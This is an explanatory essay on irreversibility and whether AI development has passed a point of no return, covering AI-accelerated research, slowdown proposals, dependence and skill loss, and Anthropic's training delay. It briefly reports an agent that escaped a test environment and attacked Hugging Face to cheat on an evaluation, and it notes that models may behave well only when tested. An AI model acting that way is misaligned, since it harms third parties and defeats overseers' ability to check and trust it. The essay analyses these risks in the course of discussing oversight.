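Waiting can do irreversible harm too. A vaccine that regulators hold back for another year of tests can't save the people who die in that year. Limits set in advance can also close off options that nobody was considering at the time. Martimort and Guillouet give the example of Austria, which banned nuclear power in 1978, before greenhouse gases were a major public concern, and added the ban to its constitution in 1999. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more fossil fuel instead, and a constitutional ban is hard to reverse if people change their minds about which danger is worse.

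An expiry date makes a limit easier to drop, but politicians can keep renewing the limit. Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops in 2005, and parliament has extended it several times. The extensions may reflect what the Swiss want, but the moratorium is no longer a short pause to learn more.

Option value also depends on people who aren't making the decision today. In the dam example, waiting was worth 25 because the biologists were certain to discover anything valuable and the government was certain to listen. Suppose instead that p is the chance that they discover it and the government then leaves the valley alone. Waiting is now worth

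5 + 20p

and building at once is still worth 15, so waiting is better only if p is above 50%. If the biologists would find the valuable thing 80% of the time and a future government would heed them 60% of the time, p is 48%, and the government might as well build now.

Some options disappear even if future governments are willing to use them. Land reserved for a flood barrier is useful only if nobody builds houses on it first. Gans worries that AI developers are concentrating on a few designs, so that if these turn out to be harmful, there may be no workable alternative. The suggested remedy is to fund other designs now, even if few people use them. Keeping an option open can therefore be expensive, and planners should weigh that cost along with the cost of delay.

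Keeping an option open also leaves it available to people who would use it badly. If the present government expects its successors to be reckless, it may do better to protect the valley permanently, even though it gives up the chance to learn that a dam would have been harmless. But rulers who want to entrench themselves can make the same argument about whoever might replace them.

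## Whether AI development has passed a point of no return

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, opened his essay *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return. In theory, someone falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special on crossing it, so the phrase suits a point of no return that people pass without noticing. In July 2026 Altman said on a podcast that "We are now, like, in the singularity", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*.

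Altman doesn't seem to think the outcome is settled, since he goes on to discuss in the 2025 essay how to make AI safe and share its benefits widely. He also describes progress as "one smooth curve", which need not have a threshold. The claim that AI development has passed a point of no return could mean that AI has begun to improve itself, that nobody can stop its development, or that society can no longer do without it. Any one of these could be true without the others.

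### Self-improvement with human help

Altman's claim about self-improvement was modest. He called the use of AI to speed up AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and accepted that this was different from a system updating its own code without help. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, thought new research supported Altman and described the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that changes its own code one step at a time and tests each new version on programming problems. After 80 rounds, its score on a common test rose from 20% to 50%. But the program changed only the software around a language model and left the model itself unchanged.

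Evidence that AI is speeding up AI development is now much stronger. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. It found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, although the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but this figure was very uncertain. On that estimate, Anthropic would be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

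Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. Those using its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, but the figures could be accurate for individual tasks. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, takes as long as before, the whole job is only about 1.8 times as fast. Counting code can also exaggerate the gain. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were each producing eight times as much code, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain.

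Some of the apparent speed-up could have other causes. METR's main index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow during its comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, found faster progress on three of four measures but linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Those models can't easily explain everything METR found, because METR's comparison period included the first of them. Outsiders can't check the rest of the case, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

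In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better methods had driven recent gains in capability more than bigger training runs had. If so, an AI that is good at finding better methods is working on the main source of progress, which is another reason to take AI's contribution seriously. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and even a brilliant automated researcher would have to wait for its experiments to run.

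### When improvement would sustain itself

AI can contribute to its own improvement without being able to keep that improvement going. Suppose each unit of progress by human researchers makes AI good enough to add r units of its own, which then lead to r² more, and so on. The total is

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

as long as r is below 1. With r at 0.5, AI doubles what people achieve, and with r at 0.9, it multiplies it by ten. In both cases progress would die away if people stopped contributing. If r is 1 or more, improvement continues without them for as long as the computers, power and data last.

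The threshold is therefore r = 1, and a doubled pace doesn't show which side of it Anthropic is on. With r at 0.5, the pace would eventually double and stay there, but with r above 1, it would also double before rising further. METR saw no evidence of anything that would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times.

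The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman thinks nobody has shown that AI has passed a point of no return. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Klainerman takes the event horizon to mean a system that can improve itself autonomously, and argues that existing systems have improved only parts of the process, under human direction. The essay compares this with attempts to create life in a laboratory, where chemists can make many of a cell's components but have never got them to sustain one another. Klainerman also doubts that optimisation can produce a new way of thinking, and asks what measure of error a machine could have minimised to discover calculus.

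Automating AI research is less daunting than the comparison with life suggests, because an AI company already has a working research process and can replace the people in it one task at a time, whereas chemists must get an entire cell working before any of it can reproduce. Klainerman expects that people will still make the major improvements that need new ideas for the foreseeable future. But AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's latest models, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

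Even so, the METR report, which came out a few weeks after Klainerman's essay, does not refute the central objection. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. OpenAI attributes its faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation.

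Forecasts of what comes next differ widely. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full self-improvement less than a year away. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data and finds that the company's research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of 2027. Klainerman, by contrast, expects people to keep making the major advances. Kaplan's essay supports both the importance of new methods and the need for computing power to find them, so it doesn't settle which view is right.

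At least one company, Anthropic, set a marker in advance. Its safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and Zvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra saying it appears to have been crossed already. McCandlish promised the company's own analysis within weeks. Crossing the threshold would mean that research had sped up a great deal, which is a much weaker claim than r being above 1.

### Whether anyone could stop it

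Whether anyone can stop AI development depends on who tries and how. A company can stop its own models. In July 2026 an agent running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the incident was not a singularity, because the models were still pursuing a task people had given them and OpenAI could shut them down.

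Stopping the whole industry is much harder, because a company that stops alone may be overtaken. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to make their models safer. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported the proposal. President Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and Chinese state media described it as an attempt to hold China back. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* concluded that the slowdown would not happen.

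Amodei notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the US government has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and has backed independent evaluators inside AI companies. Neither step limits the pace of development. But a lack of political will counts as irreversible only if something prevents that will from returning, and both governments' positions shifted a little within three months.

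Amodei writes in his second essay that halting AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". These are separate claims. His reasons include the benefits of AI and the danger of letting authoritarian states build it first, but someone could accept both reasons and still think that governments could stop AI development if they wanted to. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

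A slowdown also needs something to measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed shared limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that this measure, on which lower scores are better, has tracked the arrival of new abilities since GPT-2. Kaplan replied that later training can make a model far more capable without changing its score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the figures Kaplan used.

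| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Limits on computing power have a similar weakness. California's SB 53 law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with less than that. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and auditors based inside the companies. This could work, but companies would have to let outsiders see a great deal, and a country that didn't trust its rivals might not believe the results.

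### Whether society could do without it

People might also lose control because they come to depend on AI, even if it never improves itself unaided. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people to run them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, while firms need workers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, the people in charge have less reason to care what everyone else wants.

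People could pass the point of no return without any AI rebelling. A firm that replaces its staff with AI can undercut one that doesn't, and a government that gets most of its revenue from such firms has less to fear from unhappy voters. The firms can also spend some of their profits on lobbying against new rules. Each loss of influence makes the next harder for people to resist, and this could happen while elections continue and living standards rise.

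The argument rests mostly on assumptions. One is that AI will become cheaper and better than people at nearly all work, including governing. Another is that institutions serve people mainly because they need their labour. Some historical evidence supports the second assumption, since governments that live on oil revenue tend to be less democratic than those that depend on taxes, although political scientists dispute the cause. Retired people are a counterexample, because they do little paid work but have a lot of political influence through voting. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that retired people live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and that nobody knows how long voting would give people influence if hardly anyone's work was needed.

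Loss of skill is a more specific way to become dependent. A mathematical model from 2026 has a critical level of AI capability beyond which human skills decay faster than they recover. A simple version shows how such a level can arise. Let s be a person's skill on a scale from 0 to 1, and p the share of the work they do unaided. Practice builds skill and disuse erodes it:

ds/dt = 0.5 × p × s(1 − s) − 0.1 × s

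where time is in years. Someone who does all their own work settles at a skill of 0.8. Now suppose people hand over the work whenever AI does it better than they do. AI with a capability of 0.79 changes nothing, but at 0.81 people stop practising, and after ten years their skill is down to 0.29. If the AI then became less reliable and dropped back to 0.7, they would still be better off using it. It would have to fall below 0.29 before they took the work back, which is hysteresis again. If it disappeared altogether, they would need about six years of full practice to regain a skill of 0.7.

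The sharp threshold comes from the assumption that people stop practising entirely as soon as AI is slightly better. If they had to do half the work unaided, their skill would settle at 0.6 however good AI became. The numbers in this version are invented, and real skills may fade and return at very different rates.

There is some evidence of skill decay. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who had started using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth of the relevant type in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall. It also did not test whether the doctors' skill came back with practice, so it provides no evidence of a threshold.

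Most people who did skilled work before ChatGPT came out in 2022 are still alive and working, so a society that gave up AI now would lose a lot but could probably recover. Recovery will be harder once the people who learned to work without AI have retired. AI companies themselves are the most dependent on AI. Anthropic's models wrote 80% of its new code in May 2026, according to the newsletter Telling the Future.

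### How unlikely is a decisive moment?

People in many periods have thought they were living through the most important time in history, which is a reason to distrust the claim today. The philosopher Derek Parfit called the present the "hinge of history". MacAskill argues in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that the present is very unlikely to be the most influential time, meaning roughly the time when a person can expect to do the most good with a given amount of resources.

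One of MacAskill's arguments uses base rates. If civilisation lasts 10,000 centuries and we have no reason to pick out ours, the chance that it is the most influential is one in 10,000. Evidence that is a hundred times as likely to appear in the most influential century as in any other would raise that only to about 1%. His other argument is that people's ability to influence the future has generally grown as they have learned more, so later generations will probably be able to influence it more than we can.

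Andreas Mogensen replied in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* that MacAskill's definition of influence is ambiguous in important ways, and criticised both arguments. The base rate does depend on a choice that the evidence doesn't settle. Giving every century an equal chance implies that a decisive moment is as likely in the ten-thousandth century as early on, although permanent lock-in can happen only once. An alternative is to assume that each doubling of the number of people ever born halves the chance that the decisive moment is still ahead. About 117 billion people have been born so far, and perhaps another 12 billion will be born in the next hundred years. This gives about a 9% chance that the decisive moment comes in that time, nearly a thousand times the first estimate.

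The trend towards growing influence is also weak evidence against an early lock-in, because a lock-in would end the trend. MacAskill later estimated that this century will remove about a third of the uncertainty about the value of the future, which gives our time far more weight than one century in 10,000.

AI could have passed a point of no return without this being the most influential time in history. Farming and the industrial revolution were probably both irreversible, and they can't both have been the most influential. A low prior on this being the most influential time is a good reason to doubt that AI will decide the whole future of civilisation, but it has little bearing on whether governments can still slow AI down or whether doctors can still work without it.

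### The six-week delay and the 14-day wait

Slowing down may be worthwhile if there is a reasonable chance that AI development has not yet passed a point of no return, but its value depends on how the time is used. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

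The delay may postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks, because Anthropic's smaller research projects and its competitors' work are continuing. If each such delay postponed them by only 2 or 3 days and the effects added up, it would take about 120 to 180 delays to gain the extra year that Amodei hoped for in September.

A delay can also help by giving Anthropic time to prepare for the danger, which is its stated aim. A hundred people working on safety for six weeks would do about 12 person-years of work, which could be valuable even if the danger came no later. But a company could move staff to safety without postponing anything, so the delay itself adds something only if it lets Anthropic fix, before training, problems that would be harder to fix later. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026), in reference to earlier slowdowns, that the industry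 needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" more than separate decisions by each company.

Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop more powerful ones. The legacy formula shows how little a quiet fortnight may prove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a fault that will eventually cause visible harm. If harm would take two weeks on average to appear, 14 quiet days reduce that chance to about 4%:

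0.1 × e⁻¹ / (0.9 + 0.1 × e⁻¹) ≈ 0.039

If it would take a year on average, the chance falls only to 9.7%. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that Amodei has proposed an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. The table includes both 60 and 90 days.

| Quiet period | Remaining chance if harm takes two weeks on average | Remaining chance if harm takes a year on average |
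|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3.9% | 9.7% |
| 60 days | 0.2% | 8.6% |
| 90 days | 0.02% | 8.0% |

The wait is meant to give researchers time to examine the model before it contributes to the next one. An examination can find a fault long before it does any damage, whereas simply waiting, even for 90 days, would do little about slow harms. If the tests catch 80% of faults, a model that passes has only about a 2% chance of having one, however slowly the harm would appear. The value of the fortnight therefore depends mainly on the quality of the tests. That is hard to judge, because models are becoming better at recognising tests, and a model that behaves well only during tests could pass them all.

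The wait is probably only a small burden for Anthropic, since its researchers can keep using the previous model. The company finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, one every month or two. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would be at least as long as most of those gaps, so researchers would usually be building the next model with help from one at least a generation old.
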